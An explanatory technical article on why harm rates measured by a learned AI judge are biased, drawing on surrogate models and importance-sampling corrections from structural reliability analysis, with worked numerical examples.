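# Bias in harm rates measured by a learned judge, and the importance-sampling correction used in reliability analysis

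## Failure probabilities, harm rates and the evaluators that stand in for the truth

Reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates how likely a structure or machine is to fail when its loads, materials and dimensions are uncertain. The field took shape in the mid-1970s and now underlies building codes such as the Eurocodes. Much of the work consists of running a computer model on many random combinations of inputs and counting the failures. Realistic models are slow, so engineers often train a fast approximation, called a surrogate, and count the failures it predicts instead. Errors in the surrogate's predictions then carry over into the count.

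People who test AI systems also rely on a stand-in. They want to know how often a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a prompt, produces something harmful. Human reviewers can tell, but they are slow and expensive, so a second model, the judge, labels the outputs instead. Engineers can remove the error their surrogate causes and still keep using it. They use the surrogate to choose which cases to simulate, then run the real simulation on those. How much of this method AI evaluators can use depends on how closely the two problems match.

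### The failure probability of a structure

*Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (Sudret, 2012) describes a reliability problem as starting from a random input and a performance function. The input x is a list of numbers describing geometry, material properties and loads. Its distribution f(x) comes from measurements or, if there are none, from expert judgement. The performance function g(x) turns the input into a safety margin, which is zero or below exactly when the system fails. Calculating g usually means running a finite element model, which divides the structure into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics over them. One run can take hours or days.

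Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) use a toy case in *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*. It has two inputs, each following a standard bell curve around zero, and a safety margin g = 5 − x₂ − 0.5(x₁ − 0.1)². At the average input (0, 0) the margin is 4.995, which is comfortably safe. At (3, 1) it is −0.205, which is a failure. Failure is rare because inputs that far from the average seldom occur.

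The failure probability p is the chance that a random input x gives g(x) ≤ 0, meaning the system fails. Let I(x) equal 1 when the system fails at x and 0 otherwise. Then p is the average of I(x) over the input distribution. Plain Monte Carlo estimates this average by drawing N inputs, running the simulation on each, and dividing the number of failures by N.

The estimate is imprecise when failures are rare. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N), and dividing by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(Np) when p is small. Np is the expected number of failures, so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures are observed. If p = 0.0001, 10,000 runs produce one failure on average and the relative error is 100%. About 37% of such studies would record no failures and estimate the probability as zero. Reducing the error to 10% takes about a hundred failures, and therefore a million runs,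 which would take 114 years on one machine at one hour per run.

### The harm rate of a language model

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) sets up the AI problem in nearly the same form. A model answers a prompt. An expensive oracle, such as a human expert, gives each prompt-answer pair a reference label of 1 for failure or 0 otherwise, and a cheaper judge also labels the pair. The harm rate is the share of outputs, under a stated distribution of use, whose reference label is 1.

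A harm rate means little unless the distribution it was measured on is stated. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), from Pinterest's measurement team, counts views rather than posts, since one post may gather many views and another none. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules but collects half of all views, the rate is 0.1% by post and 50% by view. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI put the share of conversation turns that "would be marked as potentially violating" its harassment policy at about 0.056%. That figure is based on conversations people had been having with an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and different conversations would give a different rate. It also leaves out the company's other safeguards.

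A language model adds a second source of randomness, because it samples its words and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study only this source by fixing a query and asking how probable a harmful answer is. They point out that even a one-in-a-million probability of harm yields an average of one harmful output a day at a million queries a day.

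Rates near 0.0001 occur in practice. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and said such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. This figure describes what users write, not harmful replies. The same Monte Carlo formula applies, so people would have to review about a million outputs to measure a harm rate of 0.0001 to within 10%. That workload makes a learned judge appealing. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model cut their turnaround about fifteenfold and their costs more than tenfold compared with human review alone.

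### Sampling error, bias and the ways a judge can be wrong

Sampling error is the chance variation in an estimate from one sample to the next, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the difference between an estimator's average value and the quantity being estimated, and more samples of the same kind do not reduce it. Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs are truly harmful but the judge flags 0.3%. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the judge might flag anywhere from none to six. In a sample of a million, it will flag very nearly 3,000, so the estimated harm rate will be about three times the true rate.

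Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same point formally in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. As the number of judged cases grows, the uncertainty from the test set vanishes, but the raw judged share converges on the rate at which the judge assigns positive labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the problem as confusing the probability that the judge labels a case positive with the probability that the case is truly positive. The direction and size of the gap between these probabilities depend on the judge's false positive and false negative rates and on the harm rate itself.

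Three numbers describe those errors. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags. The false positive rate is the share of truly harmless outputs that it flags. Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. Measuring any of these requires a calibration set, which is a set of outputs that have both a judge label and a reference label.

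Judges differ greatly in the errors they make. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 model outputs. A classifier built for the task had a sensitivity of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, had a higher precision of 0.940 but a sensitivity of only 0.174, so it missed more than four in five harmful outputs.

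Precision is the number most likely to mislead, because it depends on how common harm is in the test set. The published figures imply that about 270 of the 596 outputs were harmful and that the classifier's false positive rate was about 0.16. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the classifier's precision would fall from 83.5% to about 0.6% on traffic where one output in a thousand is harmful. Its error rates on real traffic would surely differ from those on a test set, but a precision figure from a set that is nearly half harmful is of little use for judging a deployed system.

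All of this assumes that the reference label is correct. Lee and colleagues assume that human labellers agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when the human labels are faulty, the measured sensitivity and false positive rate describe the judge's agreement with the annotator rather than its accuracy.

### Importance sampling

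Importance sampling deals with the cost of rare failures. Instead of drawing inputs from their natural distribution f(x), the analyst draws them from a proposal q(x) that makes failures common, and then multiplies each result by a weight that undoes the favouring:

estimate of p = (1/N) × the sum over all draws of I(x) · f(x)/q(x)

A case that the proposal draws ten times too often counts for a tenth each time.

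Suppose a mast can fall only in a storm. Storms come on one day in 1,000, and the mast falls on one storm day in ten, so p = 0.0001 per day. An engineer who knows that storms are dangerous simulates 2,000 days and makes half of them stormy. Each storm day has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 100 of the 1,000 storm days end in a fall, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.0001. The relative error is about 10%. Plain Monte Carlo needed a million runs to reach the same error.

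The method works only if every case that could be a failure has a positive chance of being drawn, which is called the coverage condition. If ice can also bring the mast down on calm days, with probability 0.00005, the true failure probability rises to about 0.00015. If the engineer simulates only storm days, the estimate converges to 0.0001 however long the simulation runs, and the results give no sign that a third of the failure probability is missing.

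Even when the condition is met, a single study can give a poor estimate. With half the 2,000 days calm, an ice failure shows up in about one study in twenty. When it does, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate from 0.0001 to about 0.0011. The average over many such studies is correct, but nineteen in twenty give an estimate that is too low. Owen (2018), in a set of lecture slides titled *Monte Carlo*, warns against proposals that come close to zero where the natural distribution does not. One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of cases from the natural distribution. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10.

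Owen's example shows how much the choice of proposal matters. A software project has ten tasks of random length, and the goal is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70 days. Plain simulation produced 2 overruns in 10,000 tries, an estimate of 0.0002. Making every task four times longer on average produced many overruns, but one of the 10,000 draws carried 43% of the total weight, so the weights were useless. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date. With 200,000 draws, this gave a probability of about 0.000032, with roughly 1,200 times less variance than plain sampling. The plain simulation's estimate had been about six times too high by chance.

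The perfect proposal draws only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer, but building this proposal requires already knowing p. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, treat it as a target to approximate, and note that a badly chosen proposal can give an estimate with a larger variance than plain Monte Carlo.

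### Deciding what counts as a failure, and deciding where to look

A surrogate predicts where failures lie, so it is an obvious tool for approximating that perfect proposal. Used this way, the learned model shapes q(x) in the formula above, which determines where to sample. The real simulation still supplies I(x), which determines what counts as a failure. If engineers instead count failures on the surrogate directly, the learned model supplies I(x).

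*Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes a procedure that uses a fast, approximate model to choose inputs and a slow, more accurate model to determine which of them fail. The analyst runs the fast model on a large number of inputs, keeps those for which it predicts failure, and fits a smooth distribution to them. The analyst then draws new inputs from this distribution, called the proposal, and runs the slow model on each. If the proposal covers everything the natural distribution can produce, the importance-sampling estimate of the failure probability is unbiased, even though the fast model is wrong in places. The estimate is biased if the fast model is also used to determine which of the new inputs fail.

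In the example of the mast without ice, suppose a surrogate predicts a fall on one storm day in five, twice the true share. An engineer who counts failures from its predictions will report 0.0002, and importance sampling will only produce that wrong figure faster. If the engineer instead uses the surrogate only to sample storm days more often, and runs the real simulation on the days drawn, the estimate is 0.0001. The surrogate's errors therefore bias the estimate when it is used to classify failures, but only add runs when it is used to guide sampling, provided coverage holds.

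Engineers disagree about how to divide the budget. The usual practice is to use most of the expensive runs to make the surrogate accurate and to treat the proposal as secondary. Renganathan and Booth favor the reverse, arguing that most runs used to train the surrogate fall outside the failure region and add nothing to the estimate.

In AI evaluation, learned models often both guide the sampling and label the results, so the word "unbiased" needs care. At Pinterest, a risk score makes suspicious posts more likely to enter the daily sample, while a small floor keeps every post's chance above zero. Dobi and colleagues specify that the score is for "sampling only, never a label". The labels come from a language model, and the weights do not correct its errors. Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered, less safe version of the model under test and reweight them, while a separate judge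 decides which answers are harmful. Their estimator is unbiased for the probability that the judge calls an answer harmful, but importance sampling does not address whether people would agree with the judge.

The match between the fields is close but not exact. Sudret assumes a simulation that always returns the same output for the same input, whereas two reviewers may disagree about the same answer. Engineers can also always compute the weights because they write down f(x) themselves, but nobody can write down the distribution of everything users will type. Pinterest avoids this problem by sampling from the finite list of posts people saw that day, whose view counts are known. Angell and colleagues avoid it by fixing the query, because the probability that a language model assigns to each possible answer can be computed.

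| Role | Reliability analysis | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of random cases | Input distribution | Distribution of use |
| Verdict that defines failure | Performance function, zero or below | Reference label, harmful |
| Cheap stand-in for the verdict | Surrogate | Judge |
| Quantity sought | Failure probability | Harm rate |

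## Why a stand-in evaluator gives a biased probability

The bias in a surrogate's estimate of a failure probability, or in a judge's estimate of a harm rate, depends on how many false positives and false negatives it produces and whether they cancel out. The share of cases it classifies correctly is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias.

### Wrongly failed cases and missed failures

If the surrogate and the real simulation were both run on every possible input, they would agree on most of them. An input is a wrongly failed case if the surrogate predicts failure but the system is safe, and a missed failure if the surrogate predicts safety but the system fails.

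An engineer who counts the surrogate's failures over an unlimited sample gets the probability of the failures on which both agree, plus the probability of the wrongly failed cases. The true failure probability is the same agreed part plus the probability of the missed failures. Subtracting the truth from the estimate cancels the agreed part:

estimate − truth = P(wrongly failed) − P(missed)

The derivation uses no facts about structures or simulations, so it also holds for a judge, with the reference label in place of the simulation.

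The mast that can fall in a storm or under ice has a true failure probability of about 0.00015 per day. Suppose a surrogate correctly predicts all the storm falls, also predicts an equal number of falls that do not happen, and never predicts a fall from ice. The falsely predicted falls have probability 0.0001 and the missed falls 0.00005, so the estimate is 0.0002, which is 0.00005 too high. This surrogate is right on 99.985% of days. A surrogate that never predicted a fall would be right equally often, but its estimate would be zero.

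The two kinds of mistake can also cancel. If the surrogate wrongly failed only half as many storm days, its estimate would be exactly right, although it would still misjudge one day in 10,000. In *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models*, Wagner, Latz and colleagues (2020) start from the worst case, where nothing cancels and the error in the failure probability is at most the total probability of the inputs on which the approximate and exact models disagree. They add that a limit on the absolute error is of little interest when failures are rare. An error of 0.00015 would be negligible for a system that fails one time in ten, but it is as large as the mast's whole failure probability.

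*Value of Information Analysis via Active Learning and Knowledge Sharing* (2020) describes a rule for when to stop training a surrogate. Engineers consider wrong predictions separately among the inputs predicted to fail and those predicted to be safe, then use both to derive the largest relative error that the failure probability could have. They stop training once this error drops below a threshold.

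### A small average error is not enough

Engineers commonly assess a surrogate by its average error, the typical gap between the safety margin it predicts and the true one. Li and Xiu (2010) showed in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* that even an arbitrarily small average error does not guarantee an accurate failure probability.

Suppose the performance function equals a tiny positive number δ over a region that holds 30% of the probability, so the system is safe there. Everywhere else the function is well away from zero, and the overall failure probability is 0.001. Suppose also that a surrogate is exact outside the region and 2δ too low inside it. The surrogate then predicts −δ throughout the region, which counts as failure, so it estimates a failure probability of 0.301. If the performance function is a load in tonnes and δ is one gram, the surrogate is never wrong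 by more than two grams, yet its failure probability is 301 times too high. A stricter accuracy requirement does not prevent this in general, because for any tolerance an engineer sets, a small enough δ keeps the surrogate's error within it.

In Li and Xiu's examples, the performance function stays fixed while the surrogate improves without limit. A failure counts only when the margin is strictly below zero. In one example the margin is exactly zero for every input, so the system never fails. The surrogate predicts −1/N for every input, which approaches the true margin as N grows. But because −1/N is always negative, the surrogate predicts failure everywhere, and the estimated failure probability is 1 instead of 0 for every N.

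In another example, a single input is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The margin is −1 for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so the system fails half the time. Li and Xiu approximate this step with polynomials of increasing degree. The mean squared error shrinks to zero, but the polynomials oscillate around the true values and fall below zero on about half of the safe inputs, so the estimated failure probability stays near 3/4.

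Li and Stinis (2015), in *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement*, summarise the result by calling direct sampling of a surrogate "fundamentally flawed". That is stronger than the examples support. They all place a large lump of probability exactly on the failure boundary, the set of inputs where the margin is zero, and in many real systems the margin varies more smoothly. *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification for Fiber Orientation in Composite Molding Processes* (2024) gives a guarantee for such systems. If the margin has a probability density that never exceeds some value M, and the surrogate's root-mean-square error is e, then

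error in the failure probability ≤ 3 × (M × e)^(2/3)

A small average error therefore helps when there is no lump, but the guarantee is weak for rare failures. If the margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, M is about 0.4, and limiting the error in the failure probability to 0.0001 requires e to be below about 0.0000005. If the true failure probability is 0.0001, the estimate could still be double that. Most surrogates probably do much better than this worst case, partly because the formula uses the density at its peak, whereas rare failures occur in the tail, where the density is low.

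Wagner and colleagues use that low density to bound the bias for physical models that engineers solve on a grid, where the approximation error comes from the coarseness of the grid rather than from learning. Their bound is proportional to the grid error multiplied by a standard approximation of the failure probability, so it shrinks as failures become rarer. The proof assumes that the error stays below a fixed limit for every input and that the failure region is convex, which rules out dents and separate pieces. An engineer who has trained a surrogate on a few dozen runs usually cannot guarantee either condition.

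### Errors near the failure boundary

The verdict depends only on the sign of the margin. In the toy case of the previous section, the true margin at the average input is 4.995. A surrogate that predicts 4 there is off by 0.995, but its verdict is still correct. At the input (3, 1), the true margin is −0.205, and an error of +0.3 makes the surrogate label a failure as safe. In *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, Gao and Karniadakis (2026) state that a surrogate can misclassify an input only if its error there is at least as large as the true margin's distance from zero.

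They use the condition to split the error of an estimate into bias and sampling error. Their estimate comes from importance sampling in which the surrogate also decides which draws are failures:

average error ≤ C × e^(2κ/(κ+2)) + (p̂/√N) × √χ²

The first term bounds the misclassification bias, where e is the surrogate's root-mean-square error over the inputs that the proposal draws and C is a constant. The second term is the sampling error, where p̂ is the failure probability according to the surrogate and N is the number of draws. χ² measures how far the proposal is from the ideal one for the surrogate's failures, and it can be infinite if the proposal does not cover some of them. More draws reduce the sampling error, but the bias term does not contain N.

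The exponent κ describes how much probability lies close to the boundary. Gao and Karniadakis assume that the chance of drawing an input with a margin within τ of zero is at most a constant times τ^κ. If halving τ halves this chance, κ is 1 and the bias depends on e^(2/3), the same power as in the bounded-density guarantee. Li and Xiu's examples violate the assumption because inputs with margins within τ of zero hold a large share of the probability however small τ is. Their remedy is to run the real simulation wherever the surrogate's value is close to zero, which targets these inputs.

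Rare failures make the failure boundary harder to learn, because a surrogate trained on typical inputs has few examples near it. Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation*, demonstrate this with a simulation of the hot gas around a probe entering Titan's atmosphere. The simulation has four uncertain inputs, and failure means that an indicator of radiated heat exceeds a threshold. They ran the simulation ten million times for reference and trained a polynomial surrogate on 70 runs. When the threshold was set so that 1% of cases fail, the surrogate gave 1.03%, a relative error of 3%. When it was set so that 0.1% fail, the surrogate gave 0.1495%, a relative error of nearly 50%.

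The two errors are similar in absolute terms, at 0.0003 and 0.0005, but the second matters far more because the quantity it distorts is ten times smaller. None of the 70 training runs was a failure under the stricter threshold, so the surrogate had to extrapolate into the failure region. Gaymann and colleagues then ran the simulation on 56 more inputs close to the predicted boundary and fitted a local surrogate there, which moved the estimate to 0.1002%. The direction of the original bias was not predictable either. In two simpler test problems in the same study, the initial surrogate's estimates were too low, by about 7% and 4%.

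Kriging is the surrogate that engineers most often refine in this way. It takes its name from D. Krige, a South African engineer who used it to estimate mineral reserves. For each input, it provides both a predicted margin and a standard deviation that expresses how unsure the prediction is. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Draw a large Monte Carlo sample of inputs and run the real simulation on a few of them.
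2. Train the kriging model on those runs and count the failures it predicts in the whole sample.
3. Choose the input whose true margin would do most to improve the predicted boundary, run the simulation there, and retrain.
4. Repeat until the estimate settles or little doubt remains about the classifications.

Sudret describes a common method for choosing the next input, which divides the size of the predicted margin by its standard deviation. A small ratio means the input is close to the predicted boundary, the prediction is very uncertain, or both. According to *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023), engineers usually stop choosing new inputs when the ratio is at least 2 for every input in the sample. Each input then has at most a 2.3% chance of being on the wrong side of the boundary.

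That 2.3% comes from the kriging model, so it is only as good as the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. If a structure can fail in a way that none of the training runs came near, the model may confidently predict a safe margin there, and the procedure will stop without sampling that region. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) compares search methods and addresses this problem. It describes the estimates left by unlearned failure modes as unconservative, the engineers' term for a failure probability that is too low and makes a system look safer than it is.

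Gao and Karniadakis measured how much the choice of training points matters on a test problem with four separate failure regions. Plain Monte Carlo with a billion runs gave a failure probability of 0.00000121. They compared two ways of refining a neural-network surrogate, each using roughly 200 runs of the real performance function. Choosing spread-out points near the estimated boundary gave an average estimate of 0.00000124. Choosing points at random gave 0.00000076, more than a third too low. Individual random-selection estimates varied by about 24%, so chance would move an average over 50 repetitions by only three or four percent. Nearly all of the shortfall must be bias, and the random points had left parts of the boundary poorly learned.

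### The flagged rate of a judge

For a judge, sensitivity and the false positive rate determine both kinds of mistake. Write θ for the harm rate. The judge flags a share of the harmful outputs equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the harmless ones equal to its false positive rate, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + false positive rate × (1 − θ)

Lee and colleagues derive this equation for a judge that marks answers as correct, and the algebra is the same for one that marks them as harmful. Subtracting θ from both sides gives the identity from the start of this section in a new form:

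flagged rate − θ = false positive rate × (1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity) × θ

False positives come from harmless outputs, which make up nearly all traffic when harm is rare. A judge with a tiny false positive rate can therefore wrongly flag more outputs than it misses, even if it misses a large share of the harmful ones.

Suppose a company runs a judge over one million conversations, of which 1,000 are truly harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.5%, far below the roughly 16% implied for the purpose-built classifier in the previous section.

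| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Truly harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags 5,895 conversations, a rate of 0.59% against a true rate of 0.10%. Only 900 of the flagged conversations are harmful, so its precision is 15%. The judge's count exceeds the true count of 1,000 by 4,895, which equals the 4,995 conversations it wrongly flags minus the 100 harmful ones it misses, as the identity requires.

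The usual error bars don't reveal this bias. A 95% confidence interval around the flagged rate would run from about 0.57% to 0.60%, which looks precise but is far from the true rate. The judge's accuracy doesn't reveal the bias either. The judge labels 99.5% of the conversations correctly, but a judge that flagged nothing would label 99.9% correctly.

Making the judge better at catching harm would make the estimate slightly worse. With perfect sensitivity, the judge would flag the 100 harmful conversations it now misses, and the flagged rate would rise to 0.60%. Halving the false positive rate would lower the flagged rate to 0.34%, still more than three times the true rate. The two kinds of mistake would cancel only if the false positive rate were about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 harmless conversations.

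The same judge would do well on a test set where harm is common. Lee and colleagues show that the flagged rate is too high whenever the true rate is below

false positive rate / (false positive rate + 1 − sensitivity)

and too low above it. For this judge the crossover is at about 4.8%.

| True harm rate | Flagged rate | Flagged rate ÷ true rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.4% | 0.92 | 98% |
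| 5% | 4.98% | 1.0 | 90% |
| 1% | 1.40% | 1.4 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 5.9 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 51 | 1.8% |

As harm becomes rarer, the flagged rate approaches the false positive rate, so further reductions in harm barely change it. If the company halved the number of harmful conversations from 1,000 to 500, the judge would flag about 5,448 conversations instead of 5,895, a fall of less than 8%. A small change in the false positive rate could easily offset that fall.

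Such changes are likely, because the false positive rate is an average over the harmless outputs the judge sees. A chatbot for nurses gives many harmless answers about overdoses, and a judge would probably flag a larger share of those than of harmless answers about algebra. The flagged-rate equation is exact for the traffic used to measure the two error rates, but its accuracy on other traffic depends on whether those rates still apply.

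### Where judges and surrogates differ

The identity holds in both fields, but engineers know more about where their surrogate is wrong. Sudret points out that a kriging model reproduces the simulation exactly at its training points, with zero standard deviation there. Since repeat runs give the same output, each run removes all doubt about the output at one input and reduces it at nearby inputs.

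Not every surrogate has this property. A polynomial fitted by least squares generally passes close to its training points rather than through them, and Gao and Karniadakis note that standard neural networks do not come with reliable estimates of their own uncertainty. A judge is even less reliable in this respect, because in Lee and colleagues' setup its label need not match the human label on any given case, even one it has already seen. If developers train a language model on an output that people labelled harmful, or include that output in its instructions, the model may still label it harmless. More human labels can lower a judge's error rates, but they do not guarantee that it will label any particular output correctly.

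Text also has no counterpart to the safety margin. An engineer who sees a margin of 0.02 knows that the structure nearly failed, and can compare it with other margins because they share the same units. A reference label is only 0 or 1, so a barely harmful reply and an appalling one both get a 1. Many judges produce a score, and an evaluator can send outputs with middling scores to human reviewers. But a middling score reflects the judge's uncertainty, not how close the output is to the boundary people would draw between harmless and harmful. Changing "milligrams" to "grams" in an answer about medication can make safe advice lethal, and a judge might confidently label both versions harmless.

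This makes missed harms especially hard to find. An engineer looking for missed failures can start with the inputs near the predicted boundary. In the example above, 100 of the 994,105 conversations the judge passed were harmful. If the scores of the harmful ones do not set them apart, reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 conversations, on average, to find one.

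## How reliability analysis corrects the bias, and what the correction costs

An engineer can correct a surrogate's estimate by running the real simulation on some inputs and measuring how far off the surrogate is. The number of simulations needed depends mostly on which inputs the engineer chooses, because random inputs would nearly all be safe cases that the surrogate already classifies correctly.

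### A score, a proposal and a correction factor

Dubourg and colleagues use the surrogate itself to choose those inputs. If the true margin at input x follows a bell curve centred on kriging's predicted margin μ(x), with kriging's standard deviation σ(x), the chance that it is zero or below is

π(x) = Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The score π(x) is close to 1 where the surrogate confidently predicts failure, close to 0 where it confidently predicts safety, and 0.5 on the predicted boundary. At one safe input in their two-variable toy case, the surrogate wrongly predicts a failure, but its score there is only 0.6.

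The score expresses the surrogate's uncertainty, not randomness in the simulation. Dubourg and colleagues call its average over the input distribution, E[π], the augmented failure probability. Picheny had earlier proposed using this average as the estimate. Dubourg and colleagues object that it mixes the randomness of loads and materials with the surrogate's uncertainty, and that nobody can work out how much each contributes.

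They keep E[π] but multiply it by a correction factor, which they derive as follows:

1. The failure probability p is the integral of I(x) f(x), the failure indicator times the input distribution.
2. Multiplying and dividing by the score changes nothing, so p is also the integral of [I(x)/π(x)] × π(x) f(x).
3. The product π(x) f(x) adds up to E[π] rather than 1. Dividing it by E[π] gives a proper distribution, h(x) = π(x) f(x)/E[π], which serves as the proposal.
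4. Substituting h into the integral gives

p = E[π] × (average of I(x)/π(x) over inputs drawn from h)

The average in the last line is the correction factor. The proposal h puts more probability on inputs that are both likely to occur and likely to fail. If the surrogate were perfect, π would equal I everywhere, h would be the ideal proposal, and the correction factor would be 1.

Estimating E[π] takes only surrogate predictions, so the engineer can use a very large sample. To estimate the correction factor, the engineer draws inputs from h and runs the real simulation on each. A safe result counts as 0 and a failure counts as 1/π(x), so a failure with a score of 0.2 counts as 5.

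The mast from the earlier sections, which falls with probability 0.00015 per day, is a worked example. As before, it falls on one storm day in ten. We also assume that one day in 100 is icy and calm, and that the mast falls on one in 200 of these icy days. A surrogate scores every storm day 0.2 and every icy day 0.01. All other days are safe, and the surrogate scores them 0. The table shows the average results when the engineer simulates 3,000 days drawn from the proposal.

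| | Storm days | Icy days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all days | 0.001 | 0.01 | |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.01 | |
| Share × score | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Days simulated | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Falls | 200 | 5 | 205 |
| Value of each fall (1/score) | 5 | 100 | |
| Total value of falls | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

The surrogate alone gives 0.0003, twice the true value. The correction factor is 1,500/3,000 = 0.5, and the corrected estimate is 0.00015.

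### Coverage and near-zero scores

The engineer estimates E[π] and the correction factor from two independent samples. Each estimate is right on average, so their product is too, however inaccurate the surrogate is. This requires the coverage condition, which here means that every failing input has a score above zero.

Kriging satisfies the condition in theory. The score is exactly 0 or 1 at training inputs, where it is correct, and positive everywhere else. But it can be so small that an engineer will never draw the input in practice. For example, if the surrogate predicts a margin ten standard deviations above zero, the score is about 10⁻²³.

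Suppose the surrogate rates icy days as safer, scoring them 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Icy days then make up only about 15 of the 3,000 simulated days, and about 93% of studies will contain no ice fall. Those studies estimate the failure probability at about 0.0001, and their relative error, calculated from storm falls alone, appears to be only about 5%. In the other 7%, a single ice fall counts as 10,000 and raises the estimate to about 0.0008.

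The general formula for the correction factor's relative error is

(relative error)² = [average of I(x)/π(x)² over draws from h ÷ (correction factor)² − 1] / N

where N is the number of real runs. Dividing by the square of the score is what makes near-zero scores so damaging. With icy days scored at 0.01, 3,000 runs give a relative error of about 16%. With icy days scored at 0.0001, the same precision takes about 185,000 runs.

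False alarms are a much smaller problem. Suppose the surrogate gives a score of 1 to every true failure and also to safe inputs with the same total probability. The correction factor is then 0.5, and 100 real runs are enough to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. The number of runs needed is the same whether the system fails once in a thousand cases or once in a billion. Rarity affects only E[π], which the engineer estimates from the surrogate's predictions, which take little compute, and the difficulty of training a good surrogate.

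Unbiasedness also requires drawing the samples from h, and there is no simple way to do that. Dubourg and colleagues use a Markov chain, a random walk that visits each input in proportion to h if it runs for long enough. They keep only about one step in ten because successive steps are similar. A finite walk follows h only approximately, and if it never reaches a separate failure region, the estimate will omit that region.

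### Tests on a simple function and a shell roof

Dubourg and colleagues tested the method on a sum of independent random variables, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The system fails when the sum is at least three standard deviations above its mean. They also tested it on a curved shell roof with 93 random variables, which describe irregularities in the roof's shape, thickness and material. The roof fails if it would buckle under a load of less than 0.18 megapascals. The probabilities in the table are in thousandths.

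| Test | Surrogate alone, E[π] | Correction factor | Corrected estimate | Reference | Real runs | Runs for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 variables | 5.03 | 1 | 5.03 | 4.78 | 112 | 522,000 |
| Sum of 50 variables | 1.95 | 0.99 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1,800 | 1,100,000 |
| Sum of 100 variables | 1.83 | 0.93 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 2,700 | 1,450,000 |
| Shell roof | 0.206 | 0.641 | 0.132 | 0.127 | 9,464 | 20,000 |

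With 100 variables, the surrogate alone gives an estimate about 6% too high. The correction brings the estimate to within 2% of the reference, a difference about as large as the sampling error of each figure, and uses more than 500 times fewer real runs than plain Monte Carlo. But this function is easy for a surrogate to learn, because the margin is a constant minus the sum of the inputs.

With two variables, the correction factor is exactly 1, yet the corrected estimate is 5% above the reference. The factor is 1 because all 100 runs in the correction sample were failures with scores of essentially 1, so the surrogate's estimate did not change. The estimate and the reference both have sampling error. This case is simple enough to solve by numerical integration, which gives about 4.92 thousandths, so the reference is about 3% too low and the corrected estimate about 2% too high. Neither error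 is unusual for samples of these sizes, so the 5% gap is probably due to chance rather than leftover bias.

The shell roof is a better test because its surrogate was badly wrong. Without the correction, the estimate would have been 62% above the reference, far more than sampling error could explain. The corrected estimate is 4% above it, but both figures have relative errors of 12% to 14%, so the test could not have detected a modest remaining bias.

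For the roof, the corrected method saved only about half the runs, partly because the reference came from subset simulation, which is more efficient than plain Monte Carlo. Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a chain of less rare events and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Plain Monte Carlo would have needed about 400,000 runs to match the corrected estimate's precision, more than 40 times as many as the corrected method used.

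Even so, 9,464 runs is a lot for a relative error of 12.5% in the correction factor. If the surrogate's only fault had been false alarms with a score of 1, estimating a correction factor of 0.641 to that precision would have taken about 36 runs. Some real failures probably had very low scores and so received large weights when the engineers happened to draw them, as the ice falls did.

### Re-running the inputs near the boundary

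Li and Xiu's examples showed that a surrogate with a tiny average error can still give a badly wrong failure probability. They proposed a different remedy, a hybrid method that Li and Stinis also describe. The engineer draws inputs from the natural distribution and uses the surrogate except where its predicted margin is close to zero, between −γ and γ. For those inputs, the engineer runs the real simulation instead.

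The surrogate can then give a wrong verdict only if its error exceeds γ. If its root-mean-square error is e, the probability of an error that large is at most (e/γ)². Choosing

γ ≥ e/√ε

therefore keeps the error in the failure probability below any chosen limit ε, apart from sampling error.

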